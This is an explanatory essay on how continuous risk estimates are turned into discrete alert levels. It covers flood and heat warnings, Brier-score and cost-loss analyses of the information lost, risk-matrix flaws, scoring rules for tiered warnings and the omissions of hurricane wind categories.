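# What is lost when continuous risk estimates become discrete alert levels

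## How an alert-level scheme works

An alert-level scheme is a way of announcing risk in a few ordered classes. A weather service, a health agency or a company judges how great a danger is, assigns it a class such as yellow, amber or red, and publishes the class, usually with advice or orders about what to do. Governments use such schemes for floods, heat, hurricanes, volcanoes, epidemics and famine, and since 2023 several AI developers have used something similar for the abilities of their own models. *Alert and Warning Frameworks in the Context of Early Warning Systems* (Villagrán de León, Pruessner and Breedlove, 2013) reviewed more than 150 schemes for natural hazards. Most had three or four levels, and the full range was one to seven. Traffic-light colours were the most common labels.

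The judgement behind an alert level is nearly always more precise than the level itself. A forecaster may put the chance of heavy rain at 66%, but weather services convert such estimates into a few colour-coded levels because people who have to decide quickly find these easier to act on.

### One forecast, five steps

In a hypothetical city that floods in heavy rain, the weather office warns only about days with more than 100 mm of rain.

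The office starts with an *estimate*, the graded judgement of risk before anyone assigns it a level. It can be a probability, an expected amount of harm, a measured quantity such as wind speed, or an assessment of what a technology can do. On Tuesday afternoon, the forecaster looks through several dozen runs of a weather model and puts the chance of more than 100 mm of rain on Wednesday at 66%.

The office fixed its *cut points* long before this storm. A cut point, called a threshold in some schemes, is the value of the estimate at which one level ends and the next begins. This city's are 10%, 40% and 70%, borrowed from a worked example in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, by Taggart and Wilke (2025) of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology. The office issues nothing below 10%. It issues a yellow warning from 10%, an orange one from 40% and a red one from 70%. Yellow, orange and red are *levels*,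 the few ordered classes that a scheme publishes. In some schemes they are called tiers, phases or categories.

A person or a formula then assigns the level. Since 66% lies between 40% and 70%, the formula gives orange. The duty forecaster may overrule it, if the ground is already soaked, for instance, but sees no reason to today.

At five o'clock the office publishes an orange warning for Wednesday. The 66% stays in the forecaster's notes.

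Publishing an alert level sets off its *triggers*, the actions, payments or duties that the scheme attaches to that level. In this city, an orange alert requires the roads department to close two underpasses and the hospital to call in extra staff. Under a red alert, the schools would also close.

Replacing an exact estimate with the level it falls in is called *coarsening*. Afterwards, nobody outside the office can tell Wednesday's 66% from a 41%, and one can calculate how much information is lost. Other problems come from how people behave around the cut points. A *cliff effect* is a jump in response or outcome between two nearly equal estimates on opposite sides of a cut point. For example, the underpasses would have stayed open at 39% but closed at 41%. *Threshold gaming* means adjusting the estimate, the evidence or the definition to land on the preferred side. A forecaster who dreads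 the argument over closed schools might look at model runs that point to 71% and settle on 69%. *Delayed escalation* means declaring a higher level later than the evidence available at the time warranted. The office might already have its 71% on Tuesday evening but wait for the next morning's model run before going to red.

### The same steps in working schemes

Real estimates are seldom a single probability, and some deliberately lean one way. The Flood Forecasting Centre's *Flood Guidance Statement*, a daily flood forecast for England and Wales, presents a reasonable worst case, the upper range of what could happen, so floods are often milder than forecast. A reader who takes the published level for the forecasters' best guess will wrongly think them alarmist.

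Cut points are more complicated when a warning depends on severity as well as probability. In the full version of the Australian example, the forecaster gives three probabilities, for more than 100, 150 and 200 mm of rain. Each probability falls into one of four likelihood bands, a grid gives a colour for each combination of band and rainfall class, and the warning takes the highest of the three colours. The rainfall classes overlap on purpose, so a day with 210 mm counts in all three. Taggart and Wilke show the problem with separate classes by comparing two forecasts. One gives a 9% chance to each of moderate, severe and extreme rain, and the other gives 11% to moderate rain and nothing to the rest. If the lowest cut point is 10%, only the second forecast produces a warning, although the first is plainly more threatening, with a 27% chance of at least moderate rain.

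England's heat-health alerts have moved far from formula towards judgement. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) issues them with the Met Office, the national weather service, mainly for the health and care sector and emergency responders. The levels are green (no alert), yellow, amber and red. Until June 2023, an alert depended on the probability that temperatures would reach a fixed threshold. The two bodies now make a joint assessment, and temperature is only one component of it, according to UKHSA's *Weather-health alerting system user guide*. In the June 2024 version of the guide, a daytime high of 30°C outside London corresponds to a medium impact and to 20% more deaths than expected. But the assessors also consider how long the heat will last, warm nights, humidity, air pollution, the number of regions affected, public holidays, the resources available, and significant political or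 media interest, which has no obvious bearing on how many people the heat will harm.

UKHSA defends this arrangement as flexible, which has some merit because 31°C is more dangerous in a region where the hospitals are already full. But an outsider cannot tell from an amber alert why it was issued. Taggart and Wilke argue that in any warning scheme with loose criteria, two forecasters who estimate the same probabilities can issue different levels, and nobody can properly check the warnings afterwards.

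Once issued, an alert level usually passes through several organisations. UKHSA sends a heat alert to NHS England, whose regional teams pass it to local health boards, which pass it to the organisations that treat patients. Local authorities send it separately to care homes and social services. Software also handles levels, and can misclassify them. In October 2026 the Met Office changed the words on the grid behind its warnings, so that impacts are now labelled minor, moderate, significant or extreme. One reason, according to Netweather's *Warning matrix update ensures UK alerts display accurately on smartphones and apps*, was that Google and Apple displays had been putting British warnings in the wrong category, because their systems look for particular words and ignore the colour. The change also brought the Met Office into line with the flood agencies. Lattimore, Millard and colleagues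 (2026) acknowledge in *Common Warnings Framework for flood risk in England and Wales* that these bodies had used similar grids in different ways.

Schemes differ most in the actions each level triggers. Guatemala's disaster agency, CONRED, has a written list of actions for every colour, which Villagrán de León and colleagues reproduce. At yellow, its staff monitor the event and check that equipment and people are available. At orange, they move equipment into place, partly activate the national emergency centre and coordinate voluntary evacuation. At red, the centre goes into full operation. UKHSA's action cards are less prescriptive, listing actions that hospitals, care providers and charities should consider at each colour.

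A scheme can also lack a step. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) compares two American colour scales. The Forest Service's fire-danger rating rests on measurable indicators, such as humidity and flame length, and comes with plain instructions, such as avoiding campfires. The Homeland Security Advisory System, a terrorism scale that the government dropped in 2011, borrowed the colours but not the indicators or instructions. Critics objected that nobody could tell how officials chose the threat level or what to do differently when it changed. In the terms used above, the system had no visible cut points and no triggers for the public.

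### What a level stands for

Two schemes can share all five steps and still publish different kinds of statement. The simplest kind gives the measured size of a hazard. The Saffir-Simpson scale, for example, sorts hurricanes into five categories by maximum sustained wind speed. The National Hurricane Center's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale* starts Category 1 at 74 mph and Categories 2 to 5 at 96, 111, 130 and 157 mph. The rating does not account for storm surge, tornadoes or flooding from rain.

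The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which governments, UN agencies and aid organisations use jointly, closely resembles an alert-level scheme. It places areas in one of five phases (minimal, stressed, crisis, emergency or famine) according to how badly people are eating, how many are malnourished and how many are dying. Analysts weigh the evidence and agree on a phase for the present, and often for the coming months, because no instrument can measure it directly the way an anemometer measures wind speed.

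British weather and flood warnings combine likelihood with impact. The Flood Forecasting Centre's grid, in its version of April 2026, shows how this works.

| Likelihood | Minimal impact | Minor impact | Significant impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | green | yellow | amber | red |
| Medium | green | yellow | amber | amber |
| Low | green | green | yellow | amber |
| Very low | green | green | yellow | yellow |

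Five of the sixteen cells are yellow. One is a medium likelihood of minor flooding, which the centre forecasts quite often. Another is a very low likelihood of severe flooding, which it forecasts rarely, and mostly to give early notice. A council might clear some drains in the first case and review its evacuation plan in the second. The centre tells users to look at the combination of likelihood and severity rather than the colour, and the Met Office's *Weather warnings guide* has similar advice about its own yellow and amber warnings. An earlier Met Office grid also had yellow cells in the bottom row. Taggart and Wilke point out that a literal reading of that grid would put the country under permanent warning, since there is always at least a small chance of severe weather. In practice, forecasters wait for some real likelihood before they issue a warning.

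Other levels describe the state of the response. Guatemala's colours come close to this, as do the pandemic phases of the World Health Organization (WHO). The 2009 version had six phases, from a new influenza virus circulating among animals to sustained outbreaks in more than one region of the world, and each phase came with a list of actions for WHO and its member countries. The phase did not depend on how ill the virus made people. WHO's Director-General can also declare a public health emergency of international concern, a yes-or-no decision that allows WHO to issue temporary recommendations to countries. Since September 2025, the international rules have included a higher step, the pandemic emergency.

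Several AI developers have published policies that oblige them to strengthen safeguards once a model reaches a *capability threshold*, meaning a specified ability. A typical threshold is the ability to give serious help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a biological weapon. Anthropic's 2023 policy introduced numbered AI Safety Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, while OpenAI's framework uses the labels High and Critical. A model can reach such a level without having harmed anyone, and without anyone having put a probability on harm.

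"Level 3" therefore means little unless the reader knows which scheme it belongs to. A Category 3 hurricane has sustained winds of 111 to 129 mph and counts as a major hurricane. IPC Phase 3 is a crisis, in which at least a fifth of an area's people cannot get enough food or can get it only by giving up what they need to earn a living. Phase 3 of WHO's 2009 pandemic scheme meant that an animal virus had infected some people but was not spreading between them well enough to sustain outbreaks, and most of the public would not have noticed. AI Safety Level 3 is a set of security measures and limits on use that a company applies to a model.

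Colours have the same problem, even within one country and for one hazard. UKHSA's *What is the difference between Weather-Health Alerts and Severe Weather Warnings?* (2026) compares England's two heat warning systems. UKHSA's alerts start at yellow, for heat that endangers mainly the old and the ill. The Met Office's extreme heat warnings, which also address the general public, start at amber, and UKHSA may issue an amber alert before the Met Office does. On a warm day in June, a care home can be under a yellow alert from UKHSA while the Met Office, using the same forecast, has issued no heat warning.

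## How much information the cut points remove

Someone who sees an orange warning in the flood-prone city knows only that the chance of heavy rain is between 40% and 70%, although the forecaster estimated it at 66%. Measuring this loss requires a way to score probabilities and an assumption about how good the forecaster is.

The usual assumption is that the forecaster is *calibrated*, meaning that events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A common score is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 (0.4 squared) if the event happens and 0.36 (0.6 squared) if it does not, while always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

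### The variance within levels

Suppose the forecaster's estimate is p, but the public sees a different number, q. If the forecaster is calibrated, the event happens with probability p, for a squared gap of (1 − q)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − p, for a squared gap of q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The p(1 − p) part remains even if the public sees the exact estimate, because a 66% chance of rain still leaves people uncertain. The (p − q)² part is the penalty for publishing q instead of p. If people take orange to mean 55%, the middle of its range, the expected score for Wednesday's storm rises from 0.2244 to 0.2365.

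Over all the days when the office issues an orange warning, the average penalty is smallest when q is the mean of the estimates on those days. The average penalty then equals the variance of those estimates, because variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The same holds for every other level. So for any number of levels and any cut points, replacing calibrated probabilities with the mean of their level worsens the expected Brier score by exactly the variance within levels, averaged over all forecasts.

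The loss depends on how the estimates are spread. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and divided into k equally wide levels, each level is 1/k wide. An even spread over a range of width w has a variance of w²/12, so the loss is 1/(12k²). Exact probabilities would score 0.167, the average of p(1 − p).

| Equal levels | Added to the Brier score | Increase over exact probabilities |
|---|---|---|
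| 1 | 0.0833 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.0208 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0.0093 | 5.6% |
| 5 | 0.0033 | 2% |

By this measure, even a fairly coarse scheme keeps most of the information. With one level, everybody hears "50%" every day and learns nothing. A single cut point recovers three quarters of the lost information, and five levels recover 96%. The rain city's cut points of 10%, 40% and 70% make four unequal levels, which lose 0.0068, a little more than the 0.0052 that four equal levels would lose.

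The calculation understates the loss, though, because it assumes that people know the average probability behind each alert level. If residents of the city take orange to mean 70% when the average is 55%, their error adds 0.0225 to the score, three times the 0.0075 that comes from the variance within orange. Experiments can test whether people do better with numbers. The calculation also excludes information that was never in the estimate, such as storm surge in the case of hurricane categories.

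Estimates for dangerous events are also rarely spread evenly. Suppose the chance of a flood is 1% on half of all days and 9% on the other half, and the office issues no alert below 10%. The variance of these estimates is only 0.0016, so treating all the days alike worsens the Brier score by about 3.5%. But the risk is nine times as high on the worse days, and someone running a riverside campsite might well want to know which kind of day it is.

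### One cut point, different users

The campsite's interest in the information depends on what it would do with it. The standard way to analyse this is the cost-loss model, in which someone can pay C to protect against an event that would otherwise cost them L. If the event has probability p, their expected loss from doing nothing is p × L, so protection is worthwhile when p exceeds C/L, the *cost-loss ratio*. A farmer who can pay £3,000 to protect a £10,000 crop has a ratio of 0.3 and should act whenever the chance of the damaging event is above 30%.

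Suppose again that estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the weather office publishes just two levels, divided at 50%. The average probability is 25% in the lower level and 75% in the upper one. The farmer compares these averages with 30%, so they protect the crop at the upper level and do nothing at the lower one. Doing nothing is a mistake when the probability is between 30% and 50%. At 40%, for instance, the expected loss is £4,000, while protection would cost £3,000. Over all occasions, these mistakes cost an average of half of 0.2 squared, or 0.02 of L, which is £200.

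A user with a ratio of 0.5 loses nothing, because the cut point is the probability at which they would start protecting. A user with a ratio of 0.1 protects at both levels, because the probability averages 25% even in the lower one. This wastes money only when the probability is below 10%, and adds an average of 0.005 of L to their expense. The table gives each user's average expense, including protection and losses, as a share of L.

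| Cost-loss ratio | No forecast | Two levels | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.275 | 0.255 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.095 |

The farmer loses more than the user with a ratio of 0.1, but still benefits from the warnings. The user with a ratio of 0.1 does not, because they take the same precautions every day, as they would without a forecast. The exact probability would have saved them a little.

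Users with a ratio of 0.25 or 0.75 lose the most, 0.031 of L. The average loss across users with ratios spread evenly from 0 to 1 is 0.0104 of L. This is half of the 0.0208 that two levels add to the Brier score, because the Brier penalty is always twice the average loss over all possible ratios. Particular users can therefore lose a substantial amount even when the Brier loss is small.

A service can use the same reasoning to choose its cut points. Taggart and Wilke do so for a fictitious town on a river. If a false alarm does harm f and a miss, meaning a flood without a warning, does harm m, the best cut point is f/(f + m). At 3 metres the river floods a causeway, and misses and false alarms are about equally annoying, so the cut point is 50%. At 4 metres the school has to close, a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, and the cut point falls to 25%. At 6 metres the water isolates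 a third of the town, a miss is four times as bad, and the cut point is 20%. These figures are for the town as a whole, and a household with a boat or a dialysis machine would choose differently.

### Rounding real forecasts

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) opens with this episode and then tests how much accuracy forecasts lose when broad verbal categories replace the numbers.

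Friedman and colleagues used data from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts, all as numerical probabilities, on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers sorted these forecasts into the categories that intelligence reports use and replaced each one with the midpoint of its category. Phrases like "we judge" only imply that something is more likely than not, so they give two levels. Low, moderate and high confidence give three. The official vocabulary of probability words has seven, from "remote" to "almost certain". An older version divides the range evenly, while the 2015 version has narrower categories at the ends, so that "remote" stops at 5%.

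The table gives the average percentage by which rounding worsened the Brier score. Friedman and colleagues calculated the change for each question and then averaged across questions, so a few questions with many forecasts don't dominate the result.

| Forecasters | Brier score before rounding | Seven levels (2015) | Seven equal levels | Three levels | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
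| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

At the end of each year, the project named the top 2% of performers superforecasters. Rounding worsens their scores the most because their forecasts were the most accurate. If a superforecaster gives 97% to something that then happens, the score is 0.0009. Rounding the forecast to 75%, the midpoint of the upper of two levels, raises the score to 0.0625, about seventy times as much. Questions like this pull up the average loss, but the median losses are also large, at 142% with two levels, 55% with three and 10% with seven equal ones.

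Friedman and colleagues looked for the smallest number of equal levels that forecasts could be rounded to without becoming measurably worse. It averaged 6.1 per question and was above seven for 42% of questions. For the average superforecaster it was 11.3. The best forecasters could therefore reliably tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance, though an intelligence textbook quoted in the paper suggests that the only difference is greater conviction. The common complaint that numerical forecasts are falsely precise is fair for distinctions of one or two percentage points. The skill does not seem to require unusual people. An hour's training in probability and working in a team both helped, while education and numeracy made no measurable difference after allowing for overall accuracy.

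The study has limits that matter for alert levels. It did not randomly assign forecasters to use words or numbers, so it measures how rounding affects numbers that people have already worked out. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, so the study is weak evidence about risks that unfold over many years. The participants were also volunteers, though professional analysts get far more training and practice.

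### The ends of the range

The losses were concentrated in the most extreme forecasts. With seven equal levels, superforecasters' scores worsened by 86% on average for forecasts below about 15% or above about 85%, but by only 2% for forecasts near 50%.

In *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, a post on a forecasting forum, niplav (2023) objects to Friedman and colleagues' method, arguing that equal slices of probability are the wrong unit because they treat 96% and 99.99999% as no further apart than 51% and 55%. If one dam has a 96% chance of holding and another has a 99.99% chance, their chances of failure are 4% and 0.01%, a 400-fold difference. Yet putting both forecasts in the same alert level adds only about 0.0004 to the Brier score if the two are equally common.

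niplav would instead measure precision in *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which stretches out both ends of the range. The post also criticises rounding itself, since rounding can improve a forecast by luck, for instance by moving a 75% forecast up to 77% when the event then happens. niplav prefers to add random noise to the log-odds and see how much it takes to worsen the score. The method found similar precision in four sets of forecasts, including the Good Judgment Project's, although the size of change that counts as worse is, as niplav admits, probably arbitrary.

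The objection to equal slices seems right to me as arithmetic, and Friedman and colleagues' own results support it.

Friedman and colleagues found that narrowing the levels at each end of the official vocabulary cut the superforecasters' average loss from 40% to 6%, even though both versions have seven levels.

Finer levels do not always improve ordinary forecasters' scores. When Friedman and colleagues rounded everyone's most extreme forecasts to the midpoints of seven equal levels, the median score improved by 0.5%. Under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it improved by 7.5%. Many of these forecasters were probably overconfident, so rounding 99% down to 93% reduced the penalty when they were wrong. This is consistent with the variance result, which assumes calibrated forecasts. A service that warns of rare disasters therefore has good reason to separate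 0.1% from 4% only if its forecasters can tell those risks apart.

### Risk matrices

Many schemes combine likelihood and severity in a grid called a risk matrix, like the Flood Forecasting Centre's. A risk matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one, which cut points on a single scale cannot do.

The risk analyst Tony Cox proved in a 2008 paper, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, that if a red cell shares an edge with a green one, some green risks are larger than some red ones. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a 2009 post on a management blog, explains the proof. It defines risk as probability multiplied by severity, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A curve connecting all the points with the same risk slopes downwards, because a more severe event must be less likely for the product to stay the same. The edges of the cells are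 vertical or horizontal, so a curve through the middle of the shared edge cuts across both cells. Part of the green cell then lies above the curve and part of the red cell below it, and the risks in that part of the green cell are larger than those in that part of the red cell.

A designer can prevent this error by separating red and green cells with at least one other colour. Cox showed that only one three-colour pattern on a three-by-three grid meets a few such basic requirements: green in the left column and bottom row, red in the top right corner and yellow elsewhere. Even then, yellow risks can be smaller than green ones or larger than red ones, because no grid of rectangles can follow the curves of equal risk.

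The errors are worst when severe events tend to be rare, as they usually are. For example, a two-by-two grid might divide both scales at 0.5 and rate a risk as low if both values are below 0.5, high if both are above, and medium otherwise. If probability and severity always add up to 0.75, a risk with a severity of 0.65 and a probability of 0.10 is rated medium, although the product is only 0.065. A risk with a severity of 0.40 and a probability of 0.35 is rated low, although its product is 0.14. Every medium risk is then smaller than every low one, so using the grid to set priorities would be worse than choosing at random.

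*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats a more practical example from Cox, based on an American military safety standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks are frequent enough for the top frequency class, but the standard classes a one-ounce spill as negligible. The first leak is therefore rated a medium risk and the second a high risk, although the first machine loses 52.5 pounds a week and the second only 10.

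It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested a matrix on twelve infection risks from blood transfusions, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), which is the condition Cox warned about, but the matrix still ranked none of the real infections in the wrong order. A misranking appeared only when the researchers added invented risks that followed the same general pattern. The matrix's coarseness was a more immediate problem, since the calculated risks within the "low" level differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers concluded that matrices can inform decisions but should not drive them.

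Cox's result counts against a matrix meant to order risks by probability times severity, but a warning service may use its colours for another purpose. In the river town, red means that the chance of a 6-metre flood is at least 20%, the point at which evacuation becomes worthwhile. A very likely flood of 3.5 metres might do more expected damage and still correctly get only yellow. This defence of the colours works only if the service has defined its severity classes and cut points, and many have not.

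### Finer levels and better scoring

Switzerland's avalanche forecasters try to recover some of the lost detail by adding a sub-level to the familiar five-level danger scale, showing whether the danger is near the bottom, middle or top of the chosen level. Techel and colleagues (2022) compared the sub-levels with avalanche observations and snowpack models, and found that conditions were, on average, more dangerous at each higher sub-level. If estimates were evenly spread, splitting each of the five levels into three would cut the loss in the Brier score from 0.0033 to 0.0004. The actual gain depends on whether forecasters can judge danger that finely, and fifteen steps is more than the average superforecaster could use.

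A service has to score its warnings to find out whether a change like this helps, but many common scores can give forecasters a reason to ignore the service's official cut points. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021) point out in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* that with these scores, the probability at which a forecaster should warn to get the best score changes from case to case. The scores they propose keep that probability fixed, and one version reduces the penalty for near misses.

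Taggart and Wilke extended this approach to risk matrices in 2025. Their score treats each cut point as a separate decision. At a cut point of 20%, the penalty is 0.2 for a false alarm and 0.8 for a miss. If the chance of the event is p, the expected penalty is 0.2 × (1 − p) for warning and 0.8 × p for not warning. The two are equal when p is 20%, so forecasters do best by following the official rule. The total penalty is a weighted sum over the cut points, and the service chooses the weights. In the river town, the step from orange to red counts ten times as much as the step from no warning to yellow, because mistakes there lead to needless evacuations or stranded residents.

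In their rainfall example, the forecaster gave a 66% chance of more than 100 mm and chances between 10% and 40% of more than 150 mm and more than 200 mm. The actual total was 136 mm. With equal weights, the forecast scores 0.5, while a forecaster who had called all three outcomes unlikely would have scored 1.8 (lower is better). The choice of weights can change which forecaster scores better. When Taggart and Wilke scored rainfall forecasts for Tropical Cyclone Jasper, which hit Queensland in December 2023, an Australian forecasting system did better than a European one under one set of weights and worse under another. They advise services to fix the weights before anyone sees the results.

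They also tested the method on a million simulated days of heat warnings, with six imaginary forecasters. Lower scores meant more accurate warning colours. A forecaster who knew only the long-run climate, and so never warned, scored 0.2267. One who also had seasonal information scored 0.0984, and one who knew the current weather pattern as well scored 0.0333. Two others had the same information as the best forecaster but used cut points that were too low or too high, and their scores were only about 5% worse. In this simulation, knowing more about the weather improved accuracy much more than setting the cut points exactly right.

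The sixth forecaster also knew the current weather pattern, but deliberately chose the wrong likelihood whenever that left the colour unchanged. This forecaster tied with the best one at 0.0333 when only the colours were scored, but scored 0.2175 to the best one's 0.0658 on the whole matrix.

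## What hurricane categories leave out

Converting a probability into a colour discards detail the forecaster had. Hurricane categories leave out more, because they are based only on wind speed, and wind is just one of a storm's dangers.

Each Saffir-Simpson category is a range of maximum sustained wind, meaning the highest one-minute average wind speed at a height of 10 metres anywhere in the storm. The National Hurricane Center estimates this speed in knots (a knot is 1.15 mph).

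| Category | Wind in knots | Wind in mph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64–82 | 74–95 |
| 2 | 83–95 | 96–110 |
| 3 | 96–112 | 111–129 |
| 4 | 113–136 | 130–156 |
| 5 | 137 or more | 157 or more |

The categories used to cover more than wind. Herbert Saffir, a consulting engineer, and Robert Simpson, then the Center's director, devised the scale in 1971. According to Soundings' *The new hurricane scale doesn’t take storm surge into account*, they meant to tie each category to a particular central air pressure and storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane pushes ashore. The Center first removed pressure from the definition, as Claims Journal (2010) reported, and then removed surge in 2010.

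*New Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale Is Implemented for the 2010 Hurricane Season* (Pierce, 2010), the official notice, explains that surge depends on a storm's size, motion and pressure as well as its wind, and on the depth of the water and the shape of the land. One surge height per category was therefore bound to be wrong for many storms. Removing the surge heights made the categories more accurate, but readers now have to look elsewhere for information about surge.

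### Water, size and speed

Most people killed by hurricanes in the United States die in water. *New data from the past ten years*, by Brennan, Brown and Pope, gives the National Hurricane Center's figures for direct deaths, which are those caused by a storm's physical forces. The figures exclude Hurricane Maria's deaths in Puerto Rico, whose specific causes are unknown.

| Cause of death | 1963–2012 | 2013–2022 |
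|---|---|---|
| Storm surge | 49% | 11% |
| Flooding from rain | 27% | 57% |
| Surf and rip currents | 6% | 15% |
| Accidents at sea | 6% | 3% |
| Wind | 8% | 12% |
| Tornadoes | 3% | 2% |

Water caused nearly nine in ten deaths in both periods, but surge accounted for a smaller share in the later one. WLRN (2025) reported that Brennan, the Center's current director, attributes the fall in surge deaths partly to better preparation on the coast. But surge kills many people in a few storms and hardly anyone in the rest, so ten years is a short time to judge by. Michael Lowry points out that Hurricane Ian caused 41 of the 50 surge deaths between 2013 and 2022. *Continental United States direct Atlantic tropical cyclone fatalities* (Muller, Idzik and colleagues, 2026) attributes 36% of deaths between 1963 and 2024 to flooding from rain and 33% to surge.

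The category is still some guide to deaths, because wind drives the surge and a stronger storm of the same size and track will usually push more water ashore. The scale is also officially meant to estimate property damage, and *The growing inadequacy of an open-ended Saffir-Simpson hurricane wind scale* (Wehner and Kossin, 2024) notes that many American properties are insured against wind but not water. Problems arise when people use a wind rating to decide whether to leave home.

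Hurricanes Ike and Helene show two ways this can go wrong. The figures come from the Center's reports, *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Ike* (Berg, 2009) and *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Helene* (Hagen, Cangialosi and colleagues, 2025).

| | Ike, 2008 | Helene, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Wind at US landfall | 95 knots | 120 knots |
| Category at US landfall | 2 | 4 |
| Greatest reach of tropical-storm-force winds over the Gulf | 240 nautical miles | 360 nautical miles |
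| Highest surge | 15–20 feet | 12–16 feet above ground |
| Most rain at one place in the US | 18.9 inches | 30.8 inches |
| Direct deaths | 21 in Texas, Louisiana and Arkansas | at least 176 in the US |

Hurricane Ike was a Category 2 storm with an enormous wind field. While it crossed the Gulf of Mexico with winds of 85 knots, its central pressure fell to 944 millibars, which Berg says would normally go with a 115-knot hurricane, a Category 4. The low pressure was a sign of the storm's breadth, and the broad winds pushed water towards the coast long before the centre arrived. On the Bolivar Peninsula in Texas, the sea cut off the evacuation routes the day before landfall, when the strong winds were still offshore. Several residents who had ignored the first evacuation orders could not get out later and died. There is no way to know how many of them would have left if Ike had been rated a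 Category 4.

Many of the people Helene killed were outside the area where its high category applied. The storm came ashore in Florida late on 26 September, local time, and moved north at 27 knots. By the time its centre neared the Carolinas the next morning, it had weakened to a tropical storm, which has no category. Rain had been falling in the mountains since the 25th, and parts of western North Carolina received three-day totals with less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in any given year. The French Broad River at Asheville peaked at a record 24.8 feet about four hours after Helene stopped being a tropical cyclone. Local forecasters warned of the flooding through a system separate from the hurricane categories, issuing 34 flash flood emergencies across the region.

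Flooding and landslides from Helene killed 94 people, according to Gizmodo. Wind killed 65, the most in any American storm since 1963, and EarthSky reports that falling trees caused 61 of those deaths. Brennan had said that wind caused fewer than 15% of the 455 direct deaths from 2013 to 2023, as reported in Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *You're gonna need a bigger number*. Adding Helene would raise that share to roughly a fifth. Yet Helene's category was a poor guide even to its wind. Georgia had 26 of the wind deaths, more than any other state, and much of eastern Georgia had sustained winds a little over 50 knots, well below Category 1, with gusts up to twice as strong. Helene's speed and size carried those gusts far inland.

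A slow storm is dangerous because its rain stays over one place. Florence came ashore in the Carolinas in 2018 as a Category 1 and caused catastrophic freshwater flooding, with 55 deaths. Sandy, in 2012, was no longer a tropical storm when it reached land, but its surge was as high as 3.9 metres (nearly 13 feet). The death toll and surge height come from *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system* (Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues, 2025).

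### Above Category 5

Category 5 has no upper limit. Hurricanes with winds of 160 mph and 200 mph both belong to it, although the kinetic energy in each cubic metre of air, which grows with the square of wind speed, is 56% greater in the second. Wehner and Kossin trace this to the scale's original purpose. The combined wind, surge and rain of a Category 5 hurricane were expected to destroy any structure, so a higher category could not have described more damage. That reasoning no longer held once the National Hurricane Center had reduced the scale to wind alone.

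Wehner and Kossin examined what the top category leaves out by ending it at 86 metres per second (192 mph) and calling anything stronger a hypothetical Category 6. Of the 197 Category 5 storms worldwide between 1980 and 2021, five would have been Category 6, all in the last nine years of that period. The researchers also calculated the strongest wind that the heat in the sea and air could sustain on each day since 1979. The chance of that limit exceeding 192 mph was 2.6 times as high in the second half of the period as in the first. They expect 2°C of warming above pre-industrial levels to raise the risk by about half near the Philippines and to double it in the Gulf of Mexico.

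The trend in real storms is less certain. Uncorrected records show eight such storms in the western Pacific between 1955 and 1966, but Wehner and Kossin discount them because the methods of the time overstated wind speeds. Their case for a growing hazard therefore depends heavily on physics and climate models, and they warn against taking the models too literally.

It is harder to find anyone who would act differently on hearing "Category 6". Only five such storms occurred in 42 years, none in the Atlantic. Four were in the western Pacific, and the fifth, Patricia, had weakened to Category 4 by the time it reached Mexico. Category 5 already stands for catastrophic wind damage, and a family that stays put for a Category 5 seems unlikely to leave for a 6. Craig Fugate, a former head of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, was one of three experts who told Associated Press (2024) that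 they saw no need for another category. Wehner and Kossin do not propose one. They concede that it would not address surge or inland flooding, and suggest only that it might make people more aware of how warming affects the strongest storms.

A sixth category would also have left the ratings of Ike, Sandy, Florence and Helene unchanged. Category 5's lack of an upper limit matters more to people who need the wind speed itself, such as engineers and insurers, and they can use that directly.

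### Steps of five knots

The Center records wind speeds in steps of 5 knots, so each category contains only a few possible values. Category 2 has three (85, 90 and 95) and so does Category 3 (100, 105 and 110). Ike, at 95 knots, was one step short of Category 3, the lowest category the Center calls a major hurricane.

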